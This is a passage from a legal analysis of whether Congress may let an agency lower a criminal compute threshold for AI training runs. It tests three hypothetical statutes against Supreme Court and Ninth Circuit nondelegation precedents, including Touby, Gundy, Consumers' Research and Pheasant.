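The open-ended statute could still survive under the ordinary test, since "necessary to protect the public" is no vaguer than the "public interest" standard for broadcasting. But its survival would depend on the answer to the question that *Touby* left open. At oral argument, a justice asked whether Congress could let the Attorney General apply any common-law crime on federal territory if this was necessary for public safety. Minear conceded that the Court could demand clearer guidance as a delegation became broader. The open-ended statute delegates much less than that example, only one number in one offense, but it gives just as little guidance.

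The guided statute is better, but it still lets the Agency choose the new number, a weakness that temporary scheduling did not have. Once DEA made its findings about Euphoria, it only had to decide whether to put the drug in Schedule I. Congress could fix this weakness by forbidding any threshold below the smallest amount of compute at which the Agency had found the dangerous capability.

The indexed statute leaves out the hazard finding because Congress has already decided what should happen when efficiency improves. Whether that is a strength depends on how one reads *Touby*. In separate opinions in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Justices Alito and Gorsuch were willing to reconsider the Court's lenient approach to delegation. Gorsuch suggested that the Court had upheld the drug law because it gave the Attorney General an essentially fact-finding job. That description is generous, since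 deciding what is "necessary" to avoid a hazard also requires judging how much risk to accept. But if Gorsuch is right, the indexed statute comes closest to what the Court upheld, provided that Congress also specifies how to measure *G*.

The indexed statute's notice rule also needs fixing, because the Agency could publish the new threshold on December 31 and make it effective the next day. The drug law required 30 days' notice. All three statutes could easily include a duty to consult another department.

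### A finding to replace "imminent hazard"

The requirement to find an imminent hazard defined the harm the Attorney General was to prevent and limited the fast procedure to urgent cases. A compute law needs an equally definite harm, but it doesn't need to require urgency for routine updates. Permanent scheduling requires no imminent hazard, and courts had consistently upheld it by the time of *Touby*. It does require a fuller procedure, so a compute law that drops the urgency requirement should keep public comment and allow developers to sue before enforcement.

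A suitable replacement would require the Agency to find that models trained below the current threshold have reached a capability named in the statute, and that this capability would materially increase the risk of a named harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. The Agency would also have to identify the models and the compute used to train them. If the model trained with the least compute used 3 × 10^25 operations, the Agency could lower the threshold to just below that figure, but no further. A judge could then check both the decision to lower the threshold and the number chosen against the published evidence. The guided statute already has most of these requirements, but the phrase "comparable harm" is vague and the Agency can still choose a lower number than this rule would allow.

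Congress should allow test results to support the finding instead of copying the drug law's emphasis on actual abuse, which might leave the Agency unable to act until after the mass-casualty attack it was supposed to prevent. Judges would then have to review a prediction about harm, which is harder to check than a record of past abuse, so Congress should also specify in the statute which tests count and how strong the results must be.

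Congress could keep a separate emergency power for sudden changes, such as a new method that cuts the compute needed for a dangerous capability tenfold within a few months. The original words would fit that power well. The Agency could lower the threshold on 30 days' notice if it found an imminent hazard, and the change would expire after a year unless the Agency completed the ordinary procedure.

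## Gundy and the competing tests for delegation

The drug law in *Touby* placed several specific limits on the Attorney General's power. The criminal law in *Gundy v. United States* (2019) seemed to contain none. The Supreme Court still upheld it by five votes to three, although no five justices agreed on the reasons. The three dissenters proposed a much stricter test, which at least one of the invented compute statutes would clearly fail.

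### A registration law with a gap

The Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act of 2006, or SORNA, requires people convicted of sex offenses to register in every state where they live, work or study. Anyone who knowingly fails to register and travels between states can go to prison for up to ten years. An offender normally has to register before finishing a prison sentence. Many people with older convictions could not meet that deadline because they had already left prison when Congress passed the Act.

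Congress had not decided how to treat these earlier offenders, who numbered about half a million. It gave the Attorney General "the authority to specify the applicability" of the Act to them and to write rules for their registration. In *Reynolds v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that they had no duty to register under the Act until the Attorney General imposed one, which he had done by a rule in February 2007.

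Herman Gundy pleaded guilty in Maryland in 2005 to sexually assaulting a minor. After his release in 2012 he moved to New York, and a federal court convicted him of failing to register there as a sex offender. His crime depended on an official's rule as well as on the statute, as a developer's would if the Agency had lowered the compute threshold below the size of a planned run.

### Why the five votes did not produce a majority opinion

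Justice Elena Kagan wrote for herself and Justices Ginsburg, Breyer and Sotomayor. She began with the statute's meaning, because a court can't judge how much power Congress gave away until it knows what the statute allows. Gundy read the clause as letting the Attorney General require all, some or none of the earlier offenders to register, and change the policy at any time. Kagan accepted that such a law would raise a constitutional question, but she didn't think Congress had written such a law.

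She read the Act as requiring the Attorney General to register all the earlier offenders as soon as feasible, with discretion only over the practical problems of the transition. She relied on the Act's stated purpose of creating a "comprehensive" national system, and on its definition of a sex offender as someone who "was" convicted, which looks back to older cases. Lawmakers had also worried about some 100,000 offenders missing from state registries. This narrow reading made the constitutional question easy, and Gundy's own lawyer had conceded that a law with that meaning would probably be valid.

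Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that the clause does not mention feasibility. He also pointed out that in *Reynolds* the government had told the Court the Attorney General did not have to act at all. His reading fits the text better, but Kagan's method matters for any vague delegation because it lets a court find limits in a statute's purpose and context that the operative clause leaves out.

Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote to uphold Gundy's conviction, but his one-page opinion adopted neither Kagan's reasoning, which four justices supported, nor Gorsuch's, which three supported. He would support reconsidering the Court's lenient approach if a majority wanted to, but thought it wrong to single out this law when no majority did. Justice Brett Kavanaugh took no part because, as SCOTUSblog explains, the Senate had not yet confirmed him when the Court heard the case. The intelligible-principle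 test remained the law because no majority had replaced it.

### What the dissent would allow

Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas joined Gorsuch's dissent, which starts from the idea that the Constitution makes lawmaking difficult on purpose. Two chambers and usually the President must agree on a new law, so the rules that restrict people's freedom should be fairly few and stable, and voters should know whom to blame for them. Gorsuch argued that these protections disappear if Congress can hand a hard decision to one official. He would allow three kinds of delegation.

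Congress may decide the policy and let someone else "fill up the details", a phrase from *Wayman v. Southard* (1825). For example, one statute let a tax official design the stamps for margarine packages, and a far more important one let the Secretary of Agriculture regulate the use of public forests to protect them from destruction. Congress must still provide standards precise enough for courts and the public to tell whether the official has followed them.

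Congress may also enact a complete rule that applies only once an official finds a stated fact. In this kind of law, called contingent legislation, Congress itself decides what follows from the finding. When Britain and France were both interfering with American trade during the Napoleonic Wars, Congress provided that if the President found that one of them had stopped, an embargo would apply to the other. Decades later, it made the Brooklyn Bridge lawful if the Secretary of War found that the bridge would not interfere with navigation.

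Finally, Congress may give the President wide discretion over matters the Constitution already assigns to the executive, such as much of foreign affairs. It may also let judges regulate procedure in their own courts.

Gorsuch thought that Chief Justice Taft had meant "intelligible principle" in *Hampton* only as a summary of these limits, and that later courts had turned the phrase into a weaker test. He saw *Touby* as a partial return to the older approach. Without fully endorsing its description of the drug law as a fact-finding assignment, he used the case to introduce three questions for any delegation:

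- Does the official have only factual findings to make?
- Has Congress set out the facts to consider and the criteria for judging them?
- Did Congress, rather than the executive, make the policy judgments?

He considered the last question the most important. In his view, SORNA failed on all three because the Attorney General could choose, without any criteria from Congress, which offenders to cover and which duties to impose on them.

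Gorsuch also described a version of SORNA that would pass his test. Congress could have required every earlier offender to register and let the Attorney General exempt those who posed no "imminent hazard to the public safety", the phrase from *Touby*. It could have added criteria, such as whether the risk of another offense falls with time. Deciding who is an imminent hazard takes judgment, yet Gorsuch offered this as a case of contingent legislation. The example helps the drafter of a compute law because his idea of a fact seems to include some findings about danger, provided that Congress has written the rule they apply to.

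### Consumers' Research and the return of a majority

The strict approach lost Roberts's vote in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). He had joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, but this time he joined Kagan's majority opinion, along with Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson. That gave the intelligible-principle test six votes.

The case concerned a charge on phone companies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the money to subsidize service for rural areas, people with low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for these programs but did not state a figure. The FCC therefore calculates a new rate each quarter:

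> rate = projected cost of the programs / projected revenue of the companies that pay

For the first quarter of 2022 the result was 25.2 percent. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that Congress had unlawfully given the FCC the power to tax, and a federal appeals court struck the system down.

Kagan asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the FCC must follow and the boundaries of its power, and whether courts and the public could tell if the agency had obeyed. The word "sufficient" set a maximum as well as a minimum, because collecting twice what the programs need would be excessive. The maximum was meaningful because Congress had also limited how the FCC could define the programs, by naming the beneficiaries and restricting the subsidies to services that are affordable, widely used and essential to education, health or safety.

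The challengers wanted a special rule for taxes, under which Congress must set a rate, a numerical cap or something equivalent. Kagan rejected it because the Court had twice refused to apply a stricter test to taxes, in *Hampton* and in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989). She also thought a numerical cap could restrain an agency less than a precise description in words. A law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would satisfy the challengers' rule but leave the agency with almost unlimited power.

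Under the statute, universal service is an "evolving" level of service that the FCC must redefine as technology advances. The challengers argued that this let the FCC rewrite the law. Kagan replied in the opinion that a definition fixed in 1996 would soon have become obsolete, and that the FCC had to apply the same criteria in every period even though the services that met them would change. A compute law that fixes a level of dangerous capability and lets the number of operations change has the same structure.

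The FCC also relied on a private company to estimate the costs and add up the revenues. The Court allowed this because the FCC kept the final decision. On that reasoning, the Agency could hire an outside laboratory to measure algorithmic efficiency, as long as the Agency reviewed and approved the result. Justice Jackson, who joined the whole opinion, wrote separately to question whether there is a separate ban on delegating to private parties.

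In his concurrence, Kavanaugh accepted a lenient test because he thought other doctrines had already eased many worries about broad delegations. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they require clear authority for major rules. He was concerned about independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot remove at will, and suggested that courts might apply a tougher nondelegation test to them because no elected official answers for their decisions. Congress could avoid that argument by giving the power to set the threshold to an ordinary executive department.

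### The dissent's case for numbers

Gorsuch dissented again, this time with Thomas and Alito. The challengers had not asked the Court to replace the intelligible-principle test, so he argued that the charge failed even under that test. He wrote that the Court had never allowed an agency to levy a domestic tax unless Congress set the rate, though he was willing to assume that a cap might also be enough. The charge had risen from less than 4 percent of the relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37 percent in 2025, partly because that revenue had shrunk.

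He answered the $5 trillion example by arguing that members of Congress would have to defend that figure to voters and so would never enact it. A numerical limit therefore has some value even when it is too loose to restrain the agency, because it shows who is responsible. The same could be true of a compute statute. A floor of 10^18 operations would not restrain the agency, since a single Nvidia A100 running at full speed performs that many in under an hour. But a legislator who voted for it would have to explain why training such a small model might deserve prison.

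In a footnote, Gorsuch attributed the result in *Hampton* to the numerical bounds on the President's power and the specific facts the President had to find before changing the duty. The indexed statute has both features, but it lets the Agency cut the compute threshold by a factor of 100, while the President could cut the duty by at most half. If Congress copied the *Hampton* limit, the threshold could not fall below 5 × 10^25 without a new vote. At the 8.4-month halving time from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper, the threshold would reach that floor in less than a year.

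### What changed in 2026

The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* calls 2025 another bad year for the nondelegation doctrine and says that commentators had expected a revival after *Gundy*. Executive power suffered a large defeat in 2026, but on grounds other than nondelegation.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on February 20, six Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The Act lets a President "regulate" importation in an emergency, but the justices held that this does not include the power to impose tariffs. President Trump had relied on the Act to impose one set of tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China because of illicit drugs, and another on most other imports because of the trade deficit (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

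The six justices in the majority disagreed about the reasoning. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that used the major questions doctrine. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources v. Trump* explains that Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The decision therefore did not change Congress's power to delegate.

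The major questions doctrine is a rule for reading statutes. A judge applying it asks whether Congress clearly gave the power away, while the nondelegation doctrine concerns whether Congress was allowed to do so. Clear wording settles only the first question. Gorsuch wrote in his *Consumers' Research* dissent that no rule of interpretation can stand in the way when Congress unmistakably hands over its lawmaking power. The three invented statutes all plainly direct the Agency to change or calculate the threshold, so the major questions doctrine should not defeat a normal update. It might matter if the Agency used the open-ended clause to lower the threshold to 10^21 operations and require licenses for ordinary university projects. A court could then ask for clearer evidence that Congress meant to allow so much.

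The government might try to avoid the doctrine by calling a compute limit a matter of national security. Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. But three justices applied it to President Trump's tariffs, even though he used them largely to pressure other countries. A ban on training runs inside the United States would be further from foreign affairs than a tariff, so the national security argument would probably help less.

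*Learning Resources* also involved the statute behind Treasury's 10^25 threshold for investments in China. The holding is about tariffs and does not decide whether that threshold is valid. A remark by Thomas, who dissented, may be more relevant to criminal law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he suggested that the nondelegation doctrine rests as much on due process as on Article I. That could give a defendant facing prison a stronger claim than a company facing a monetary charge.

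The Court then declined a direct request to change the test. A 2020 law requires an 85 percent cut by 2036 in hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used in many refrigerators and air conditioners. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives companies allowances under a shrinking national cap. Choice Refrigerants (2026), a Georgia company, argued that Congress had given the EPA no guidance on how to divide the allowances, and that the Court needs a new test if the present one permits this. An appeals court had disagreed in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* quotes Judge Florence Pan's view that Congress had enacted "a detailed program" and left the agency discretion over allocation. The Trump administration defended the law, and its lawyers opposed review in *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026).

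The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on June 22, 2026, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*. The refusal does not decide whether the law is valid. It takes four votes to hear a case, and the three dissenters from 2025 either did not get a fourth vote or did not want to hear this case. The company argued that Congress had fixed the total but not each firm's share. A compute threshold has no shares to divide, because the same number applies to everyone.

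### The invented statutes under the majority's test

The open-ended statute states a policy, to protect the public, and its wording is close to that in *Whitman*, where the Court upheld a power to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". "Necessary" could also act as a ceiling, as "sufficient" did in *Consumers' Research*, and prevent the Agency from setting a stricter threshold than protection required. But that ceiling limited the FCC because the statute described what the money was for, and the open-ended statute does not describe the harm to prevent.

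A court could repair this as Kagan repaired SORNA, by reasoning that a licensing law for very large training runs must be aimed at severe harm from the most capable models and holding the Agency to that purpose. The statute would probably survive on that reading. Adding a floor of 10^18 operations would not help much, because it resembles the $5 trillion cap.

The guided statute passes more easily, because its required findings state the policy and limit when the Agency may act. Its factors raise a small question of interpretation, because in *Consumers' Research* Kagan read a list that the FCC "shall consider" as conditions that each service must meet. The burden on lawful research can't be such a condition, so a court would presumably treat it as something to weigh.

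The indexed statute should easily pass the majority's test. Congress wrote the statute's formula and a meaningful floor, whereas the FCC devised its own formula from general instructions. The test also leaves room for judgment in applying a statute, so a challenger could not win merely by showing that measuring *G*, the gain in algorithmic efficiency, involves some choices.

### The same statutes under the dissent's test

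Gorsuch's three questions from *Gundy* produce a wider spread of results:

| Question | Open-ended statute | Guided statute | Indexed statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only factual findings? | No | Partly; the Agency also picks the new number | Yes, if *G* is a fact |
| Facts and criteria set out? | No | Yes for whether to act, no for how far | The formula is, the method of measuring *G* is not |
| Policy made by Congress? | No | Mostly | Yes, except for choices hidden in *G* |

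The open-ended statute fails. Congress has not decided what risk justifies a prison sentence, and the Agency would be writing the rule itself.

The guided statute is harder to judge. Its findings resemble the hazard finding in Gorsuch's improved version of SORNA, so the decision to act could count as contingent legislation. But the Agency would still choose the new number, which no finding determines. The government would call that choice a detail and could cite the forest law, which gave the Secretary of Agriculture more freedom than the Agency would have. A challenger would answer that the Secretary was managing public land, whereas the Agency would be regulating private companies, and that the number alone determines whether a run is lawful or a felony. The challenger seems to have the better argument unless Congress ties the new number to the evidence.

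Only the indexed statute fits the dissent's model closely. In that statute, Congress has decided that the threshold should fall in proportion to efficiency and where it should stop falling. Whether the statute satisfies the dissent's test then depends on whether *G* is a fact.

### Measuring a fact or choosing a risk

Suppose general knowledge tests put *G* at 4 and tests of mathematical reasoning put it at 20. Both results may be correct, yet an unlicensed run of 10^25 operations would be lawful under the first and a felony under the second. To choose between them, the Agency has to decide which risks justify prison.

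The government's best reply comes from *Hampton*, where finding the cost of producing barium dioxide in two countries also required choices, such as which costs to count. Gorsuch accepted that the President's task may have involved "intricate calculations", but thought one could argue that Congress had made all the relevant policy decisions. The Secretary of War likewise had to judge how much obstruction of the East River amounted to interference. If these were findings of fact, then a finding of fact can involve calculation and judgment.

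But the tariff law listed factors for calculating production costs and let interested parties submit evidence. The indexed statute has no such list, so the Agency would choose what to compare. *Consumers' Research* unintentionally illustrates how much such a choice matters, because Gorsuch and Kagan reached different conclusions without having to dispute each other's accounts. Gorsuch started from 1998 and found that the FCC's programs had nearly doubled in size after inflation. Kagan started from 1999, when all of them were running, and her figures for what companies paid show growth of about 14 percent.

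As written, the indexed statute probably leaves the Agency too much policymaking to satisfy the dissent. If Congress specified the comparison in the statute, *G* would be a fact in the sense that mattered in *Hampton*, even if it were hard to establish. Congress could also require the Agency to use the central estimate, so that the Agency would not decide how to resolve the remaining uncertainty.

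Congress could also draw on Gorsuch's version of SORNA by making 10^24 the threshold from the first day and letting the Agency exempt larger runs that it finds cannot produce a model with the named dangerous capability. The Agency could then only exempt people from a crime that Congress had defined. But many more developers would need a license or an exemption at the start, including some whose models nobody considers dangerous yet.

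## Whether defining a crime requires a stricter standard

The tests in *Gundy* and *Consumers' Research* apply to delegations of every kind, but some judges and scholars think Congress must give an agency more guidance when people can go to prison for breaking the agency's rules. The Supreme Court left that question open in *Touby*, and for decades the federal appeals courts avoided it too. In a February 2025 case about a dirt bike with no working taillight, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, held that the ordinary test is enough.

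### The dirt bike at Moon Rocks

One evening in May 2021, rangers from the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), an Interior Department agency that manages about a tenth of the land in the United States, saw Gregory Pheasant riding without lighted taillights at Moon Rocks, an off-road area north of Reno, Nevada. According to *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Lee, 2026), Pheasant ignored orders to stop, sprayed the rangers with rocks and dirt from his rear wheel, and kept going until one of them pushed a baton through his spokes. A grand jury charged him with assaulting an officer, resisting arrest and riding at night without taillights.

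BLM wrote the taillight rule under the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976. The Act requires the Secretary of the Interior to issue the regulations needed to carry it out "with respect to the management, use, and protection of the public lands". Anyone who knowingly and willfully violates such a regulation faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. The section creating this offense doesn't mention taillights or any specific act that visitors may not commit.

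In 2023, the district court dismissed the whole indictment, finding that the assault and resisting-arrest charges lacked detail and that Congress had given the Secretary too little guidance for the taillight charge to stand. The government appealed only on the taillight charge, and a three-judge panel reversed. The panel noted that the Act requires BLM to manage land for "multiple use and sustained yield" and defines both terms, which together require the Secretary to get long-term value from the land sustainably. It held that the intelligible-principle test applies even when breaking the agency's rule is a crime.

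On October 31, 2025, the full Ninth Circuit refused Pheasant's request to rehear the case, and two judges published dissents with the order, *USA v. Pheasant* (2025). Judge Patrick Bumatay would require Congress itself to define the criminal act and the penalty. Judge Lawrence VanDyke would let an agency do more, but would look harder at the guidance Congress gave it. Bumatay joined all of VanDyke's dissent except the part that set out a test, so the two did not agree on what the stricter standard should be.

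### The case for treating crimes differently

VanDyke and Bumatay argued for a stricter standard because prison takes away liberty and a conviction carries the community's condemnation. VanDyke applied the *Whitman* principle that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power, and reasoned that no power is greater than the power to punish. Bumatay added that the Constitution already treats criminal cases differently, for example by requiring a higher standard of proof and forbidding retroactive punishment.

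Sauer and colleagues reply that a power to make rules does not become more legislative because Congress attached a criminal penalty to them. BLM has to make the same judgment about night riding whether an offender pays a civil fine or goes to jail. They cite *Loving v. United States* (1996), in which the Supreme Court applied the ordinary test even to the death penalty and let the President decide which aggravating factors could expose a soldier to it. But the President commands the armed forces, and Bumatay counts military affairs among the areas where Congress has always had more freedom to delegate. *Loving* is therefore weak support for delegation in a criminal law aimed at private companies.

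Civil penalties can also be more damaging than criminal ones. Pheasant faced at most a year in prison and a $1,000 fine on the taillight charge, while a developer could have owed $1 million a day in civil fines under the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. If the size of the penalty determined how much guidance Congress must give, some civil rules would need more guidance than the taillight rule. Supporters of a stricter standard therefore have to argue that imprisonment of any length differs in kind from a civil penalty. The special protections for criminal defendants are good evidence for that view, but they mostly govern trials and punishment and do not specify how much detail a statute must contain.

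Both dissenters also argue that only Congress may create federal crimes. In *United States v. Hudson & Goodwin* (1812), the Supreme Court held that federal judges could not punish conduct that no statute had made criminal, and wrote that the legislature "must first make an act a crime". The government agrees, but says Congress created the crime here by making it an offense to violate BLM's regulations knowingly and willfully. *Loving* supports the government's position, because the Court wrote that an agency may define the criminal conduct if Congress makes the violation an offense and fixes the punishment, and the regulations stay within the field the statute covers.

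Nicolas Elliott-Smith argues in Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that Congress must define the criminal act as well as set the punishment, and that the panel was wrong to treat setting the punishment as enough. He relies on the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who defined a crime as an act or omission "in violation of a public law". That definition doesn't settle the question, because a regulation that Congress has authorized and made binding could also be a public law. Neither does *Hudson*, because the judges in that case had no criminal statute to apply, so the Court had no reason to decide how much a statute must specify.

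The dissenters' remaining argument comes from other doctrines of criminal law. Courts are quicker to strike down a vague statute if it carries criminal penalties, and under the rule of lenity they resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. VanDyke drew this comparison using *Nondelegation and Criminal Law* (Hessick and Hessick, 2021), which calls the Supreme Court's decisions on criminal delegation "confused and conflicting". Bumatay took an older example from Blackstone, about an English statute that made it a capital crime to steal sheep "or other cattle". Judges thought the last three words too vague to justify a death sentence and ignored them, so Parliament passed a new act that named bulls, cows, oxen and several other animals.

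The comparison is only partly convincing. "Other cattle" was a bad phrase because a thief could not tell which animals it covered. BLM's taillight rule is clear, and a published threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations would be too. Vagueness doctrine also keeps police and prosecutors from deciding case by case what is illegal, and a general rule issued in advance limits them just as a detailed statute would. The doctrine requires that someone define a crime clearly, but it requires Congress to do so only if one accepts something like Justice Thomas's 2018 suggestion that vagueness doctrine is really a way of enforcing nondelegation. The Court has not adopted that view.

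### What Grimaud decided

The government's main precedent is *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), which arose under the 1897 forest law that Gorsuch cited in his *Gundy* dissent. The law made any violation of the rules for public forest reserves punishable by a fine of up to $500, up to 12 months in prison, or both. The defendants had grazed sheep in a reserve without the permit that the Secretary of Agriculture's rules required. A unanimous Supreme Court allowed the prosecution. It reasoned that Congress could let an administrator address the particular conditions of each reserve, that the Secretary could not make rules for any purpose he liked, and that Congress had fixed the punishment.

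The facts of the two cases are very similar, but VanDyke argued that *Grimaud* does not settle the question. He reasoned that the Court decided it 17 years before *Hampton*, so it could not have been applying the intelligible-principle test. The Court instead asked whether the Secretary was only filling up details, which VanDyke considers a stricter test. He also thought the forest law gave clearer guidance. The Secretary of Agriculture had to preserve the forests, while BLM must balance recreation, grazing, mining, wildlife and other uses, and can justify almost any rule by favoring one use over another.

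VanDyke is right about the chronology, and the Court still treated the question as open in *Touby*, 80 years after *Grimaud*. His distinction between the two statutes is less persuasive, because the forest law also covered "use" and a grazing permit is a compromise between using a forest and preserving it.

Bumatay's rule is harder to reconcile with *Grimaud*. The 1897 law did not mention grazing or any other forbidden act, just as the 1976 Act did not mention taillights. Bumatay treats the 1897 law as the start of broad criminal delegations and acknowledges that the Court approved some of them, but he doesn't explain how *Grimaud* could remain good law if Congress must always define the act. Appeals courts have to follow Supreme Court decisions, so probably only the Supreme Court could adopt his rule in full.

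Both *Grimaud* and *Pheasant* are about federal land. The Constitution gives Congress nearly unlimited power over federal property, and the Ninth Circuit panel thought this called for more deference to Congress's choices about delegation. Some scholars whom Bumatay cites would similarly let Congress delegate freely over government property but not over citizens' private rights. A developer training a model in its own data center could therefore argue that a compute law needs tighter limits than a rule for visitors to public land. That argument would be harder to make in the Ninth Circuit, because the panel stated its conclusion for criminal delegations generally, not just those involving public land.

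### The two defeats of 1935

VanDyke counts only two cases in which the Supreme Court has found an unlawful delegation, *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* and *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. Both date from 1935 and concern the National Industrial Recovery Act, an early New Deal law. One section of the Act let the President ban interstate shipments of oil extracted in excess of state limits. The Court struck it down in *Panama Refining* because Congress had not stated when the President should impose the ban or what he had to find first. Another section let him approve "codes of fair competition" for entire industries. In *Schechter*, the Court reversed the convictions of Brooklyn poultry dealers who had violated one of these codes.

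Violating either the oil ban or a code was a crime, and VanDyke thinks this helps explain the 1935 decisions. He relies on *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), in which the Court upheld a broad delegation over savings associations and distinguished the 1935 cases because both had involved a power to turn previously lawful acts into federal crimes.

On the opposing reading, both delegations would have failed the ordinary test anyway. The Court took this view in *Whitman*, where it described one of the statutes as giving no guidance and the other as giving power over the whole economy with little guidance beyond the phrase "fair competition". *Panama Refining* was a suit by oil companies to stop officials from enforcing the ban, not a prosecution. This reading fits the 1935 opinions better, because they focus on the missing guidance. *Fahey* still matters for a compute law, since lowering a threshold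 also criminalizes acts that were previously lawful.

*Panama Refining* also shows that Bumatay's rule cannot be the whole test. Congress had named the act, which was shipping oil produced above the state limit, and had set the penalty at up to $1,000 and six months in prison. The President decided only whether the ban would apply. That seems to meet Bumatay's requirement, yet the Court held the delegation invalid. This is consistent with his rule, which he calls a minimum, but it means that a statute that satisfied the rule could still be struck down for lack of guidance. The open-ended statute shares some of the oil law's weakness, because Congress has named the act but an official decides how far the ban reaches. It is stronger in that the Agency must at least find a change necessary to protect the public, whereas the oil law required no finding.

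### What the early Congresses did

Much of Bumatay's dissent is historical. According to the Ninth Circuit order, he found one federal law before 1897 that broadly let officials decide what was criminal, and he considered it a special case. More often, early statutes forbade an act and let an official decide what the ban applied to. A 1797 law punished people who forged tax stamps, which the Treasury designed. An 1817 law punished people who cut timber on land the Secretary of the Navy chose to reserve for shipbuilding. A 1793 law banned trade with Native American tribes without a license from an official.

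The exception is the Northwest Ordinance, which the First Congress re-enacted in 1789 to govern the territory northwest of the Ohio River. The territory's governor and judges could put criminal laws from the existing states into force until the territory had its own legislature. Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley, two law professors who argue that the founding generation accepted broad delegations, cite the Ordinance as evidence that Congress could delegate the definition of crimes. Bumatay replies that the officials could adopt only laws that a state legislature had already passed, that their power was temporary, and that Congress has always had more freedom in the territories.

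Within those limits, the governor and judges still chose which acts would be crimes. The rest of Bumatay's evidence is mostly the absence of other examples, but Congress created few federal crimes in those years and so had few occasions to delegate their definition. The early record shows that lawmakers usually defined crimes themselves, but it is weaker evidence that they believed they had to.

The Alien Friends Act of 1798 provoked a constitutional argument. It let the President expel any foreigner he judged dangerous, and anyone who returned after being expelled could go to prison. James Madison objected that the Act combined legislative, executive and judicial power in one man, and wrote that criminal laws should leave "as little as possible" to the discretion of the people who apply them. But Congress had passed the law, and it expired in 1800 without a court ruling on it. The dispute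 also fits VanDyke's approach better than Bumatay's. Bumatay accepts that the criminal act, returning after expulsion, was well defined. Critics objected that Congress had set no real standard for deciding who was dangerous.

### Is the number part of the act or a detail?

The compute threshold is part of the invented crime's conduct element, but Bumatay does not require Congress to write all of that element. He distinguishes the criminal act from its "precise object", which an official may choose. For example, he accepts a law that makes it a crime to enter the United States at a time or place that immigration officers have not designated. The Ninth Circuit upheld that law in *United States v. Melgar-Diaz* (2021) because Congress had forbidden a particular type of conduct and left officials to fill in the times and places.

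The wartime price controls in *Yakus*, which Bumatay also cites with approval, are even closer to a compute threshold. Congress made it a crime to sell goods above a maximum price, and an administrator set the price. When the administrator lowered it, sales that had been lawful the day before became crimes. In the invented statute, Congress forbids unlicensed training above a maximum amount of compute, and the Agency changes the maximum. Bumatay would therefore probably treat the number as a detail, in which case all three updating clauses would satisfy his rule.

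The open-ended statute is the least secure. Bumatay allows officials to choose details within a "narrow range of conduct" that Congress has specified, and the range specified in that statute is training above 10^26 operations. If the Agency lowered the threshold to 10^21, it would extend the crime to runs between 10^21 and 10^26 operations, which no member of Congress had voted to punish. The government could answer that the forbidden act is unlicensed training, and that the size of the run is a detail officials may set, like the price in *Yakus*. That answer may well succeed, but it depends on how generally a judge describes the act. The indexed statute avoids the problem because members of Congress who vote for a floor of 10^24 have voted to let the crime cover runs down to that size.

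A broader AI law would be much more vulnerable under Bumatay's rule. Suppose Congress made it a felony to violate "any regulation the Agency issues for the safe training of AI models". The Agency could then make it a crime to use certain data, skip a test or employ an unapproved engineer, even though the statute mentions none of these acts. The 1976 land Act works the same way. A legislature worried about Bumatay's rule could reserve prison for unlicensed runs above the threshold and enforce the Agency's other rules with civil fines.

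### The invented statutes under VanDyke's test

VanDyke took his "meaningful constraint" test from *Touby* and from a 2015 dissent that Gorsuch wrote as an appeals judge. Under that test, Congress must set a clear, general rule, its application must depend on a factual finding by the executive, and the statute must contain criteria that constrain the official who makes the finding. In VanDyke's view, the drug law passes because the Attorney General had to find an imminent hazard after considering specific evidence about abuse, while the land Act fails because it requires no particular finding before BLM makes conduct a crime.

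| Statute | Ninth Circuit panel's rule | Bumatay's rule | VanDyke's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Probably valid | Probably valid, if the number is a detail | Probably invalid |
| Guided | Valid | Valid, if the number is a detail | Probably valid |
| Indexed | Valid | Valid | Probably valid |

Of these tests, the open-ended statute would probably fail only VanDyke's, because "necessary to protect the public" gives the Agency no criteria for its finding. As VanDyke wrote of the land Act, an official could use such language to support almost any choice.

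The guided statute's two required findings closely resemble the hazard finding in the drug law. A challenger would object that Congress listed factors without indicating how to weigh them, even though the burden on lawful research favors a higher threshold and gains in algorithmic efficiency favor a lower one. VanDyke objected to the same kind of unguided balancing in the land Act. But the Agency could balance the factors only after making both findings, while BLM could begin balancing at once. That restriction probably satisfies VanDyke's test, which requires criteria that constrain the finding but do not have to dictate the result.

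The indexed statute sets a clear rule that depends on a finding, the value of *G*. A judge who applied the test strictly might object that the statute gives no criteria for measuring *G*, but the formula and the floor would still limit the Agency more tightly than the drug law limited the Attorney General.

Congress would lose little by writing a compute law to meet VanDyke's test. He reports that appeals courts outside the Ninth Circuit have often checked criminal delegations against both the ordinary test and a stricter one without choosing between them. If a law satisfied both, a court would have no reason to decide which one applies.

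### Whether a felony changes the answer

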